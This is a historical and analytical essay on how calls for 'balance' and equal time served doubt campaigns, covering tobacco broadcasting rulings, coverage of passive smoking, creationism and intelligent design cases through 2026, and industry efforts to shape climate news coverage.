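The fairness doctrine required a station to air whichever side of a controversial issue its own broadcasts had left out. A station that took the tobacco companies' money therefore had to give time to their critics, but a station that refused the money to protect its listeners' health could end up having to give time to the companies.

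The ruling affected few stations while most still ran cigarette advertisements. But Congress then banned such advertisements from radio and television after 1 January 1971, which put every station in the same position as one that had refused them. Any station that continued to broadcast anti-smoking announcements might now owe the industry a reply. If nobody sponsored that reply, the station would have to air it at its own expense, giving the companies free airtime.

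The industry had some reason to expect this. Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman told the Senate in 1969 that the companies were prepared to give up broadcast advertising. At the same hearings, FCC chairman Rosel Hyde testified that a station running anti-smoking messages would have to give other viewpoints a reasonable opportunity "as long as this remains in controversy". Hyde added that this did not mean equal time or an invitation to advertise, and suggested that a sharp argument might attract more attention to the warnings than a one-sided presentation.

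Shortly before the ban took effect, the FCC changed its position and ruled that a broadcaster could reasonably decide that the health hazards of smoking were no longer controversial, and so could run anti-smoking announcements without giving time for a reply. The Tobacco Institute and several manufacturers sued. They objected that the FCC had no objective standard for when a controversy ends, and cited its 1967 rulings and Hyde's testimony as evidence that it had always treated the subject as controversial.

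In 1967 the institute had joined the parties arguing that cigarette advertisements raised no controversial issue. That argument is compatible with this later one, although the change looks like a reversal. A company can maintain that a commercial showing people enjoying a cigarette does not address health, while an announcement calling cigarettes deadly does. Each position would also have given the industry more airtime or its critics less.

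Judge Butzner, who wrote the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Larus*, answered that an agency may change its mind if it explains why. The FCC had explained that circumstances had changed since 1964. Government health reports in 1967, 1968 and 1969 had each strengthened the case against smoking. Congress had also banned the advertisements and changed the packet warning from "may be hazardous" to a statement that the Surgeon General had determined that smoking "is dangerous". The court thought the FCC could infer from the ban that Congress found the evidence essentially valid.

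The health reports are good evidence about smoking, but the ban is weaker evidence because legislators respond to voters and lobbyists as well as to research. If a regulator treats legislation as a sign that a controversy is over, an industry can keep the controversy officially open by delaying the legislation. The House committee had declined to take a position on the medical evidence a year after the Surgeon General's report.

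The companies also argued that the FCC was pressuring stations to broadcast an official view, because it planned to consider their treatment of smoking at licence renewal. The court replied that the FCC had neither required anti-smoking announcements nor forbidden pro-smoking ones. It noted that the companies had cited no case of coercion and that no broadcaster had complained. The lack of complaints is not very reassuring, since a station worried about its licence might keep quiet.

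The ruling left the industry some right of reply. The court accepted that knowledge about smoking could change and that many aspects of the subject could still cause controversy. It endorsed the FCC's examples of particular studies, statistics and proposals for remedial action. The public was entitled to hear various views on those, "including the tobacco industry's". A station could treat it as settled that smoking damaged health and still owe the industry a reply if it broadcast a disputed estimate of deaths from smoking.

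This distinction was sensible, and journalists still need something like it, because a well-supported finding usually has unsettled details. But a campaign that has lost the argument over the main point can still dispute the details. A listener who hears one expert attack another's statistics may conclude that the finding itself is in doubt.

### Passive smoking in the press

In 1981 two studies found an association between lung cancer and breathing other people's smoke. The Surgeon General and the National Research Council published reports on the harm in 1986, and the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen in 1992. The risk to a non-smoker is much smaller than the risk to a smoker, so the effect is harder to measure, and critics had more grounds for questioning the methods than in the dispute over smoking.

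Kennedy and Bero (1999), in *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking*, examined how the American press covered this research from 1981 to 1994. They collected 180 articles from the five largest newspapers and 92 from magazines, leaving out opinion pieces and letters. Two readers judged whether each article left the impression that passive smoking was a hazard and, as a separate question, whether it left the impression that the research was still controversial. They agreed on at least 93% of the answers to every question.

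Overall, 62% of the articles presented the research as controversial, and the proportion did not fall as the official reports accumulated. The results for newspapers and magazines differed in several ways:

| | Newspapers (180) | Magazines (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the impression that passive smoking is a hazard | 94% | 79% |
| Left the impression that the research is controversial | 66% | 54% |
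| Quoted a tobacco industry representative | 52% | 12% |
| Quoted a scientist, doctor or academic | 46% | 29% |
| Quoted a public health or government official | 56% | 32% |

The first two rows overlap. At least 108 of the 180 newspaper articles must have left readers thinking both that passive smoking was harmful and that the science was in dispute. Such coverage may make a smoking ban look premature, even though it does not persuade people that smoke is safe.

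The industry's case reached newspaper readers mostly through its spokespeople, who criticised the methods of other people's studies, often in vague terms. Research was a smaller source of doubt. When the newspapers' articles cited a scientific study, they presented it as finding harm 88% of the time and no harm only 7%. Only 15 of the 121 different studies and publications cited in the whole sample had known industry sponsorship, although many journal articles did not disclose their funding.

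Kennedy and Bero suggest that the tradition of balanced reporting helps to explain this, because quoting an industry spokesperson next to a scientist may imply that their views carry equal scientific weight. Advertising is another possible explanation, but it fits only the magazines. In magazines that accepted tobacco advertising, 72% of articles presented the research as controversial, against 31% in magazines that refused it. Newspapers without tobacco advertising were, if anything, more likely than those with it to report a controversy (72% against 59%).

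The study does not prove that the quotations caused the impression of controversy. Kennedy and Bero do not report whether the articles that quoted the industry were the same ones that presented the research as controversial. Magazines seldom quoted the industry, yet more than half of their articles still gave that impression, so it must also have had other causes.

The industry was trying to influence the coverage. Kennedy and Bero quote a 1989 background paper, found in R.J. Reynolds's files, that describes the Tobacco Institute's plans to bring foreign scientists to American conferences and have them talk to the media, to give key journalists a briefing book, and to find a columnist or journalism professor to write about the poor quality of science reporting. Such an article would have appealed to journalists' professional standards to justify giving the industry's views more space.

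Some of the industry's allies wrote for the public. In 1992 the magazine *Consumers' Research* published an article by the lung specialist Gary Huber that dismissed all the research on passive smoking as being of questionable quality. Kennedy and Bero found that the magazine had not told readers about his links to the industry. The cigarette companies later acknowledged in court that two of their law firms had paid him as a consultant.

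Alongside the publicity, Philip Morris used a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative obstacles that delayed the EPA's assessment by two and a half years, according to Landman and Glantz (2009). After the agency published it, the industry sued, and in 1998 a federal judge set the assessment aside on procedural grounds. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2002.

### The companies' defence and the 2006 judgment

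In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies under a civil racketeering law that Congress had designed to fight organised crime. To win, it had to prove that the companies had schemed together to defraud the public, which meant proving their intent as well as showing that their statements were wrong. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months.

In their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that before 1964 they had been commenting on an open question. They relied heavily on concessions by Allan Brandt, a historian who had testified for the government. Brandt agreed that scientists at the National Cancer Institute had rejected a study group's 1957 judgment that smoking caused lung cancer, and that the World Health Organization had hedged its own conclusion in 1960. He also agreed that "of course there was a controversy"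 and that scientists with no ties to the industry had taken part in it. The government had conceded that the companies' statements before 1964 might not have been literally false.

They also defended the research they had paid for. The council had supported about 1,200 independent researchers, who could publish whatever they found, and some reported links between smoking and disease. The Surgeon General's reports and a 1996 document from the Food and Drug Administration cited the council's research hundreds of times. When a council lawyer advised against funding a study of nicotine and the nervous system, Sheldon Sommers, a member of the scientific board, protested that the council should rename itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The council funded the study two months later.

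The companies presented this episode as proof of the board's independence, but it also shows that lawyers had been advising on which science to support. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris said more frankly that the companies wanted evidence against the charge that cigarettes made people ill. In a 1989 survey of scientists the council had funded, only one in six thought their research had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

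Both accounts of the research can be true. The council could support excellent science without interfering in it, because the companies benefited from having a research programme whatever the scientists found. As long as the companies were paying for research into whether smoking caused disease, they could tell the public that nobody knew yet.

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) accepted an important part of the defence, that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, though the evidence against smoking had grown. She nevertheless found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to falsely deny and distort the link between smoking and disease, because the companies had recognised the link in internal documents.

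Such documents date from the start of the campaign. In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist met leading researchers inside and outside the industry on a tour of the United States and Canada, and reported that all but one of the people he met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Yet in 1957 Weissman of Philip Morris had told a growers' association that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" of a link.

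In 1958 a company could truthfully have said that scientists had not reached a consensus, but it could not honestly have implied that the evidence was negligible or that its own scientists were unconcerned. Some executives may still have believed what they said, since a chemist's report does not show what his company's president thought. An industry lawyer later recalled that many tobacco officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false.

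The "open question" defence is much weaker after 1964, when the Surgeon General's report represented a consensus, according to Kessler. The companies still maintained their position for decades. In 1978 William Dwyer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, said that scientists could say no more than that smoking "may be hazardous. And then it may not be." In 1990 R.J. Reynolds wrote to the head of a primary school that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged the school to tell its pupils this. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking caused disease, but a few months later a letter sent on its behalf to the financial regulator denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

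Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government had alleged. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her summary finding that, over about fifty years, different companies had at different times suppressed and terminated research and destroyed documents. She found that they did so to protect their public positions, defend themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation. The judgment does not mean that every company did all of these things.

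The penalties were light. Kessler said that an earlier appeal ruling had limited what she could impose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported her decision and that it would appeal. In 2009 three appeal judges unanimously upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. One remedy required the companies to publish corrective statements about the effects of smoking. After further appeals, the statements appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

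## Equal time for creationism and intelligent design, 1968 to 2026

American states could ban the teaching of evolution until 1968, when the U.S. Supreme Court in *Epperson v. Arkansas* struck down an Arkansas law against teaching that humans "ascended or descended from a lower order of animals". The law came out of the same 1920s religious campaign as the Tennessee law under which the teacher John Scopes was tried. By 1968 only Arkansas and Mississippi still had such laws, and the Court found no record of a prosecution in Arkansas.

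Textbooks had done more than the bans to keep evolution out of classrooms, because most avoided the subject. This changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and the US government paid for new science teaching programmes. In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, the federal judge Overton (1982) wrote that half of American schoolchildren were by then using biology books from one of these programmes, with evolution as a major theme.

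Creationists, who believe that God created living things separately and much as they are now, could no longer keep evolution out of schools by law, so they asked for equal time. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, they had no product to sell. Many of them thought that evolution contradicted the Bible and was ruining public morals. Doubt campaigns can therefore serve a religious or cultural movement as well as an industry.

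Creationists at first asked for equal time for the Bible itself. Some states passed laws requiring teachers who covered evolution to spend as much time on the biblical account. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled in *Daniel v. Waters* that such a law favoured one religious view and so violated the First Amendment, which forbids the government to establish a religion. After that, creationists who wanted equal time needed a version of creation that a court would accept as science.

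### Bird's argument and the balanced-treatment laws

Wendell Bird made the legal case for equal time in the *Yale Law Journal* in January 1978. *Creationism and the First Amendment* (1982), a hostile but detailed critique, sets out his reasoning. The First Amendment also protects the free exercise of religion, and Bird argued that schools may not undermine pupils' religious convictions or make them profess things they reject. He reasoned that children have to attend school, where teachers and classmates press them to conform, so teaching evolution as the only account of origins burdens creationist pupils. In his view, a school could relieve that burden by giving equal time to an alternative.

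Bird accepted that a public school could not teach Genesis as science. His alternative was "scientific creationism", which included the separate creation of life, fixed kinds of plants and animals, and a recent origin for the world. He held that it rested on scientific evidence and matched the Bible only by coincidence. According to the critique, however, nothing in science suggests the world is only about ten thousand years old, and the idea comes from reading Genesis literally.

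Bird's free exercise argument also failed to show that equal time was necessary, a gap he had partly noticed himself. In a footnote, he suggested that a school could offer objecting pupils a separate biology class without evolution, which would have relieved the burden on them without changing what anyone else learned.

Paul Ellwanger, a respiratory therapist in South Carolina who ran a group called Citizens for Fairness in Education, wrote a model law requiring "balanced treatment" of creation science and evolution. He drew on several earlier proposals, including one by Bird. Arkansas enacted his text almost word for word in March 1981. The state senate had discussed it for a few minutes, and the house had held a fifteen-minute hearing at which no scientist testified.

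Ellwanger's private letters came out in the lawsuit that followed. He told one pastor that neither creation nor evolution could qualify as a scientific theory, but that he had "freely used these terms" in the bill. He advised a Florida senator not to present the campaign in religious terms, and told another correspondent that he preferred "killing evolution" to more debate. The letters are strong evidence that he used the language of science and balance as a tactic, although he plainly believed in the cause. Overton found that the Arkansas pastors who promoted the bill acted purely from religious conviction.

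The plaintiffs included the Arkansas bishops of the United Methodist, Episcopal, Roman Catholic and African Methodist Episcopal churches. Overton ruled for them in January 1982, finding that creation science was not science and that the law served only to advance religion. He also rejected the "contrived dualism" behind the request to teach two sides. Creationists assumed that life had only two possible explanations, so they counted any evidence against evolution as evidence for creation. But disproving evolution would prove creation only if no other explanation were possible.

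Louisiana had passed a similar law, which Bird defended before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987). The law did not require schools to teach evolution or creation science, but a school that taught one had to teach the other. The state argued that legislators might have used "academic freedom" to mean "a basic concept of fairness; teaching all of the evidence".

The Court rejected this argument by looking at what the law did. Louisiana teachers were already free to present any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom. It also took away their freedom to teach evolution without creation science. It provided curriculum guides and a panel of experts for creation science but not for evolution, and it protected teachers from discrimination only if they were on the creationist side. The bill's sponsor, Bill Keith, had said at a hearing that he would prefer schools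 to teach neither creation science nor evolution. The justices struck down the law 7–2. Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that its purpose was to protect students' academic freedom.

The majority said that a legislature might be able to require schools to teach "scientific critiques of prevailing scientific theories", and that teachers might be able to present various scientific theories of human origins with a clear secular intent. It struck down the law because it promoted religion. The ruling would not stop a school from giving two sides to a settled scientific question for some other reason.

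### Intelligent design and the Wedge document

Supporters of intelligent design argue that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved and must be the work of an intelligent designer, whom they usually decline to identify. One of their main arguments comes from the biochemist Michael Behe. He calls a system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any part is removed, and argues that such a system could not have evolved gradually by natural selection, because the earlier stages would have been useless. Biologists reply that the parts may have served other purposes before they came together.

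Drafts of the textbook *Of Pandas and People* link intelligent design directly to creation science. Its publisher, a Christian organisation, had drafts from both before and after the Edwards ruling. Judge John Jones compared them in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. The early drafts contained "creation" and related words about 150 times. In 1987, soon after the ruling, these words were systematically replaced with "intelligent design". The definition stayed the same, and described forms of life that began abruptly "through an intelligent agency" with their distinctive features intact, such as fish with fins and scales.

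The publisher said that dropping the words showed it had rejected creationism. Jones thought that changing the words without changing the content showed the opposite. His reading is more convincing, because authors who had abandoned an idea would have had to rewrite its definition.

The Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, became the main organisation behind intelligent design, whose supporters had studied creationists' earlier defeats. In *Teaching the Origins Controversy*, DeWolf, Meyer and DeForrest (1998) wrote that creationists had "clearly lost the war in the courts" and complained that the press treated every later dispute as a repeat of the same battles.

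In 1999 someone leaked a Discovery Institute plan, known as the "Wedge document", onto the internet. The institute hoped that scientists would accept intelligent design as an alternative within five years and that it would be the dominant view within twenty, according to Religion News Service's *Discovery Institute's `Wedge' Document Described 20-Year Strategy* (2005). It also had a wider cultural aim, which was to "defeat scientific materialism", which it blamed for moral and political damage, and replace it with the understanding that God had created nature and human beings.

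In *The "Wedge Document"*, a reply to its critics, the Discovery Institute called the plan an early fundraising proposal that had grown into an urban legend about a plot to impose theocracy. This is a fair answer to the wilder accusations, since campaigners with religious motives may still be right about biology, and fundraisers tend to promise donors a great deal. But the plan does show that the institute hoped to replace the scientific consensus, while in public it asked only for pupils to hear both sides.

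### "Teach the controversy"

In March 2002 the Ohio Board of Education, which was rewriting the state's science standards, held a public panel on intelligent design. *Goodbye, Columbus* (2002), from the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, names Stephen Meyer and Jonathan Wells of the Discovery Institute as the speakers for design. The physicist Lawrence Krauss and the biologist Kenneth Miller opposed them. The board probably thought two speakers on each side was fair, but the even split the audience saw did not reflect opinion among biologists.

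Meyer proposed a compromise at the meeting and explained it later that month in a newspaper article, *Teach the Controversy* (Meyer, 2002). Under his plan, Ohio would require pupils to learn the main scientific arguments for and against Darwinian theory, and would test whether they understood the arguments without asking them to agree. Pupils would not be required to learn about intelligent design, but teachers could tell them about it if they wished. Wells had also said that the institute wanted teachers to have this option, and that schools had stopped many who tried (Education Week, 2002).

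The proposal was much more modest than the balanced-treatment laws, and parts of it are hard to fault. Pupils learn more from weighing evidence than from memorising conclusions, and a school that tests understanding without demanding belief respects religious families. Meyer compared the subject to the New Deal, saying a history teacher should give both the Republican and the Democratic view of it. He also cited a list of 100 scientists, some from well-known universities, who had questioned the creative power of natural selection. He and Wells had given the board a bibliography of more than 40 peer-reviewed articles, which he cited as well.

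But the comparison with the New Deal holds only if experts on evolution are as divided as politicians were on Roosevelt's policies. A list of 100 doubters, like the tobacco industry's booklet of 1954, does not show how many scientists disagree with them. NCSE's *2002 Ohio Board of Education Science Standards* accepts that the 44 publications in the bibliography were valuable science but says that no peer-reviewed work supported intelligent design. Biologists can disagree about the pace of evolution, or about how much of it natural selection explains, without doubting that species share common ancestors. Isaak (2005), in *Index to Creationist Claims*, answers Meyer directly, saying there is no scientific controversy about common descent or natural selection.

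There was a public controversy, and federal politicians had encouraged schools to discuss it. Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania had proposed an amendment on the subject to the No Child Left Behind Act, a major education law. Congress left the amendment out of the act but put a version in the accompanying report. As quoted in *Darwin would love this debate* (Chapman and Meyer, 2002), the report named evolution as a topic that "may generate controversy" and recommended that pupils learn "the full range of scientific views that exist". In Meyer's own article about Ohio, the word "scientific" is missing from this quotation. Without that word, a public argument is enough to justify teaching every view, whether or not scientists actually hold it. The report also said that pupils should learn to distinguish testable theories from religious or philosophical claims "made in the name of science",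 which many biologists would have called a good reason to leave intelligent design out.

Meyer claimed that the report had the effect of law, but it explained an act that did not contain the amendment. In Edwards, the Supreme Court had said only that it did not mean to rule out every requirement to teach scientific critiques, but Meyer presented this as saying that legislatures already had a right to require them.

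Meyer had better evidence for his claim about public opinion. He cited a national Zogby poll in which 71% of respondents supported teaching evidence both for and against Darwin's theory, and 15% opposed it. The question, as he describes it, presupposes substantial scientific evidence on both sides, and few people would want teachers to hide evidence. But in a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of Americans also favoured teaching creationism along with evolution. Only 38% wanted creationism to replace evolution, so the appeal to fairness won over many people who would have rejected the older demand.

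Ohio's state board of education adopted a version of the compromise in December 2002. Pupils would learn how scientists "critically analyze" aspects of evolutionary theory, and a note said the standards did not require teaching intelligent design. The board withdrew the provision in 2006, after a court in Pennsylvania examined the slogan.

### Kitzmiller v. Dover

In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted six to three to make pupils aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of other theories, including intelligent design. It then wrote a short statement for teachers to read to biology classes of fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds. Pupils would hear that evolution was a theory and "not a fact", that intelligent design was a different explanation of the origin of life, and that they could consult *Of Pandas and People* to find out more. The statement ended by encouraging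 them to keep an open mind.

The biology teachers refused to read the statement because they thought it would misrepresent a religious belief as science. Administrators read it to the classes instead, and told pupils that their teachers would not answer questions about it. This did not fit Meyer's aim of teaching the arguments or the board's claim to be encouraging critical thinking. Pupils came away with the misleading impression that experts disagreed about evolution, and got no help in judging that claim.

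Eleven parents sued. The Discovery Institute, which held that schools should permit intelligent design but not require it, had already called the policy misguided and asked the board to withdraw it. Jones nevertheless found that the board had relied on legal advice from the institute and a Christian law firm, and had consulted no scientists. Most of the members who voted for the policy admitted they did not know exactly what intelligent design was.

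At the trial, Behe defended intelligent design as science but conceded that no peer-reviewed article supported it with experiments or calculations showing in detail how any biological system had been designed. The parents' lawyers also questioned his claim that science would never find an evolutionary explanation for the immune system, and showed him 58 peer-reviewed papers, nine books and several textbook chapters on the subject. He replied that this was still not "good enough". Jones concluded that the argument for design depended on an unreasonable burden of proof for evolution. Kehoe could demand more data on leaded petrol because few independent scientists had collected any, but biologists had already published a great deal on how the immune system evolved.

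Jones ruled against the board in December 2005. He found that its policy was religious in purpose and effect, and that several members had lied under oath to hide this. He also found that intelligent design was not science, noting that every scientific association to take a position had rejected its challenge to evolution. This finding went further than *Larus v. FCC*, in which judges had only let a regulator treat the harm of smoking as settled.

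Jones also wrote that supporters of intelligent design had tried to avoid scientific scrutiny by asking schools to teach the controversy but not intelligent design itself. He called the tactic "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard", because he thought the movement's real goal was to replace evolutionary theory. The Wedge document supports his view of the institute's long-term aim, but it is weaker evidence of individual supporters' aims. Jones accepted that many leading advocates held sincere beliefs and that people should continue to study and debate intelligent design.

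The institute's scholars answered that Jones did not need to decide whether intelligent design was science once he had found that the board had acted for religious reasons. This objection has some merit, since a judge is not an obvious authority on the boundaries of science. Irons (2007), in *Disaster in Dover*, replies that Jones had dealt with each of their criticisms in his opinion, after hearing 33 witnesses over 21 days. No higher court reviewed the decision, because Dover's voters had replaced most of the board and the new members did not appeal.

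The institute also maintained that criticism of evolution was good teaching. Meyer and Campbell (2005) objected to comparisons between a proposed policy in Kansas and the Scopes trial. They argued that Tennessee had stopped Scopes from teaching evolution, while Kansas would let pupils learn more about it. This is a good defence of teaching real disputes among biologists, but a lesson that presents common descent as doubtful would leave pupils with a less accurate idea of the evidence, however much time the teacher spends on it.

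### Academic freedom laws and the courts since 2022

After Dover, state legislators moved further from requiring equal time and began to protect teachers who chose to criticise evolution. Louisiana passed a law in 2008 to support "open and objective discussion" of scientific theories and let teachers use supplementary materials. A 2012 Tennessee law protects teachers who help pupils review the scientific strengths and weaknesses of existing theories. Legislators in both states disclaimed any intent to promote religion, and both laws name global warming and human cloning alongside evolution.

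Laws that only permit discussion are difficult to challenge in court. The Louisiana law of 1981 imposed requirements on every school, so judges could assess it from its text and history. A permissive law may have no visible effect until a teacher says something in class, and a parent would then have to find out and object.

West Virginia's even shorter law, which the governor signed in March 2024, stops schools from prohibiting teachers from "discussing or answering questions from students about scientific theories" of how the universe or life came to exist (quoted in NCSE, *West Virginia's former "intelligent design" bill becomes law*, 2024). The original bill would have protected the teaching of intelligent design by name, but the legislature removed the phrase. Amy Grady, a teacher and the state senator who sponsored the bill, explained that colleagues felt uncomfortable answering questions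 about theories other than evolution (Willingham, *West Virginia governor signs vague law allowing teachers to answer questions*).

A teacher should be able to answer a curious pupil, and few people would object to the law as Grady describes it, but legislators did not define "scientific theory". Each teacher therefore decides what counts as one, and a teacher who sincerely regards intelligent design as a scientific theory can present it that way. CKOM reports that when another senator asked whether teachers could teach pupils about intelligent design under the bill, Grady said yes. The American Civil Liberties Union of West Virginia has said it will sue if teachers use the law to push creationism.

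Such a lawsuit might now be harder to win. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about a football coach who prayed on the field after games, the Supreme Court abandoned the test that had defeated the Louisiana and Dover policies. Under that test, judges asked whether a law had a genuine secular purpose. They must now look to history and tradition instead. *Teaching Evolution After Kennedy and Mahmoud* (Gouzoules, 2026) argues that this approach is ill-suited to modern science education. The Court had made a similar point in 1987, noting that free public schools hardly existed when the Constitution was adopted, so history offered little guidance on religion's place in them.

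The Court has also become more receptive to the kind of free exercise argument that Bird made in 1978. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Neither recent case concerned evolution or overruled Edwards, but Gouzoules argues that together they are undoing the legal settlement that limited both creationist laws and parents' demands to exempt children from science lessons. An exemption would leave some children with no lessons on evolution, as the legislators of the 1920s had intended for everyone. Like the separate class in Bird's footnote, it would not present creationism as an equal rival to evolution.

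## Climate change and balanced news coverage, 1988 to 2026

The astrophysicist Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984, and it soon began defending the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1986, as public television stations prepared a programme on the plan, Jastrow and the institute's board urged station managers to air different viewpoints, as the Fairness Doctrine required. This account comes from bleu255's *1985 book "How to Make Nuclear Weapons Obsolete" by Robert Jastrow*, which relies on Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*.

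The request was reasonable, because the doctrine existed for political questions that divided the country, and whether to build a missile shield was one of them. The institute then turned to global warming, which became a major news story in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that human-caused warming was under way. In 1989 the institute published a report arguing that changes in the sun could explain much of the warming so far. The physicist Frederick Seitz, who had earlier advised R.J. Reynolds on its medical research programme, co-wrote the report.

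By 1988 the FCC had repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which had never applied to newspapers. People who disputed climate science therefore had no legal right to coverage and depended on journalists' habit of quoting both sides.

### The campaign documents

Fossil fuel companies were also planning what to tell the public. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the industry's communications, quoted internal documents in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. In 1988 and 1989 Exxon set out to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1991 coal and electricity companies set up the Information Council on the Environment to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In one advertisement, the council asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer.

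Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it lobbied against limits on emissions until 2002. In 1995 its technical advisers drafted a primer for members, in which they accepted that greenhouse gas emissions could affect the climate and found the main sceptical theories unconvincing. The coalition dropped the section on those theories from the final version, and the draft became public years later through a lawsuit.

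In 1991 these groups could point to real uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was certain in 1990 that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but thought natural variability might account for much of the warming so far. It called human-caused climate change "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021 (Kuh, 2026, in *Law and Climate Disinformation*). A company could honestly say in 1991 that scientists had not yet detected a clear human influence, but that statement was much harder to defend ten years later.

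The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, a draft from April 1998, is the best evidence that campaigners deliberately sought balanced coverage. Walker (1998) circulated it on behalf of the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body. The contributors included staff from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern and several campaign groups, among them the Marshall Institute.

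The planners wanted to stop the United States from joining the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut emissions. Opponents had mostly argued that the treaty would cost too much. The planners agreed, but thought this argument made Americans look selfish, and that attacking the science would put the country in "a stronger moral position". They also worried that press coverage was turning against them, and quoted Tom Wathen, an environmental campaigner who was pleased that most stories no longer presented global warming as a theory "over which reasonable scientists could differ".

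One of their conditions for victory was that "media coverage reflects balance on climate science" and recognises the validity of views that challenge the conventional wisdom. To achieve this, they proposed to:

- recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, to speak to the media
- brief science writers in the twenty largest media markets and give them peer-reviewed papers that undercut the prevailing view
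- persuade a well-known television journalist to examine the science behind the treaty
- work with the national science teachers' association on school materials that gave a "balanced picture"

The media programme would cost $600,000 plus advertising. Another $5 million, spread over at least two years, would pay for a data centre as an alternative to the IPCC. The planners suggested measuring progress by the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science and by sceptical scientists' appearances on radio talk shows.

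A survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" had encouraged the campaign's planners. After hearing that "some scientists believe" there was not enough evidence to blame human activity for long-term climate change, 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty. That statement was true, but it would have been true even if only five scientists in the country held the view, so a few scientists new to the public debate could help the campaign a lot.

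The planners may have thought they were correcting a distortion. They wrote that most "true climate scientists" believed the science did not support the treaty, though they gave no evidence for this. Someone leaked the plan to the *New York Times* that month. It was a draft, and the planners were still seeking funders, so it shows what they wanted but not whether anyone carried it out.

The Republican strategist Frank Luntz gave his party similar advice in a 2002 memo. He warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they thought scientists had settled the matter, and told candidates to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". The 1969 tobacco memo had also made the point that a campaign could succeed by keeping a controversy going without winning it. In 2019 Luntz told senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

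Kuh, who sits on the board of a fund that defends climate scientists in court, concludes that some fossil fuel companies clearly promoted lies about the climate, but accepts that each company's motives are debatable. Plaintiffs had filed at least eighteen lawsuits by early 2026. Kuh thinks it is still unclear whether the companies can be held legally responsible for misleading the public.

### Counting balanced articles

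Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often leading American newspapers presented the cause of global warming as an even dispute. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002 for the phrase "global warming" and found 3,543 articles, excluding opinion pieces. They read a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. In a trial run, the two researchers coded articles the same way 93% of the time.

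| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 5.9% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubts about the human contribution | 6.2% |

The 52.6% figure became famous as a measure of false balance. It amounts to 179 articles, or 28% of the full sample, since nearly half of the sampled articles did not discuss the cause of warming. In one 1995 article, the *Washington Post* quoted the forecaster Piers Corbyn, who predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the theory of man-made warming as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

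Boykoff and Boykoff compared each year's coverage with the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from the IPCC and treated as clear throughout the period. They found a significant gap in every year from 1990. That standard is a little harsh on reporters in the early 1990s, when the IPCC itself thought natural variability might explain much of the observed warming. Reporters had much less excuse for giving natural causes equal space in 2001.

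Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles that discussed what to do about global warming. In 78% of these, reporters gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious, voluntary steps to urgent, compulsory ones. They counted this as bias too, on the grounds that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action.

*The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the science journalist's blog Inkstain, objected that the study misjudged the relationship between science and policy, and that surveys showed most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. A later post, *Boykoff revisited* (2008), accepted that newspapers had a false balance problem on the science but repeated the criticism about policy. That criticism is right, because scientists can estimate what a given level of emissions will do, but how much a country should spend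 to reduce them is a political question, and reporters should give several views on it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accused Boykoff and Boykoff of making a case for censorship in its *Journalistic Balancing Act*. The 1998 planners had named the institute as a possible channel for their funds, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. A better reply is that Boykoff and Boykoff considered coverage closest to the science when it gave both views and emphasised the human contribution, as 35.3% did. This weight-of-evidence reporting does not require editors to silence anyone.

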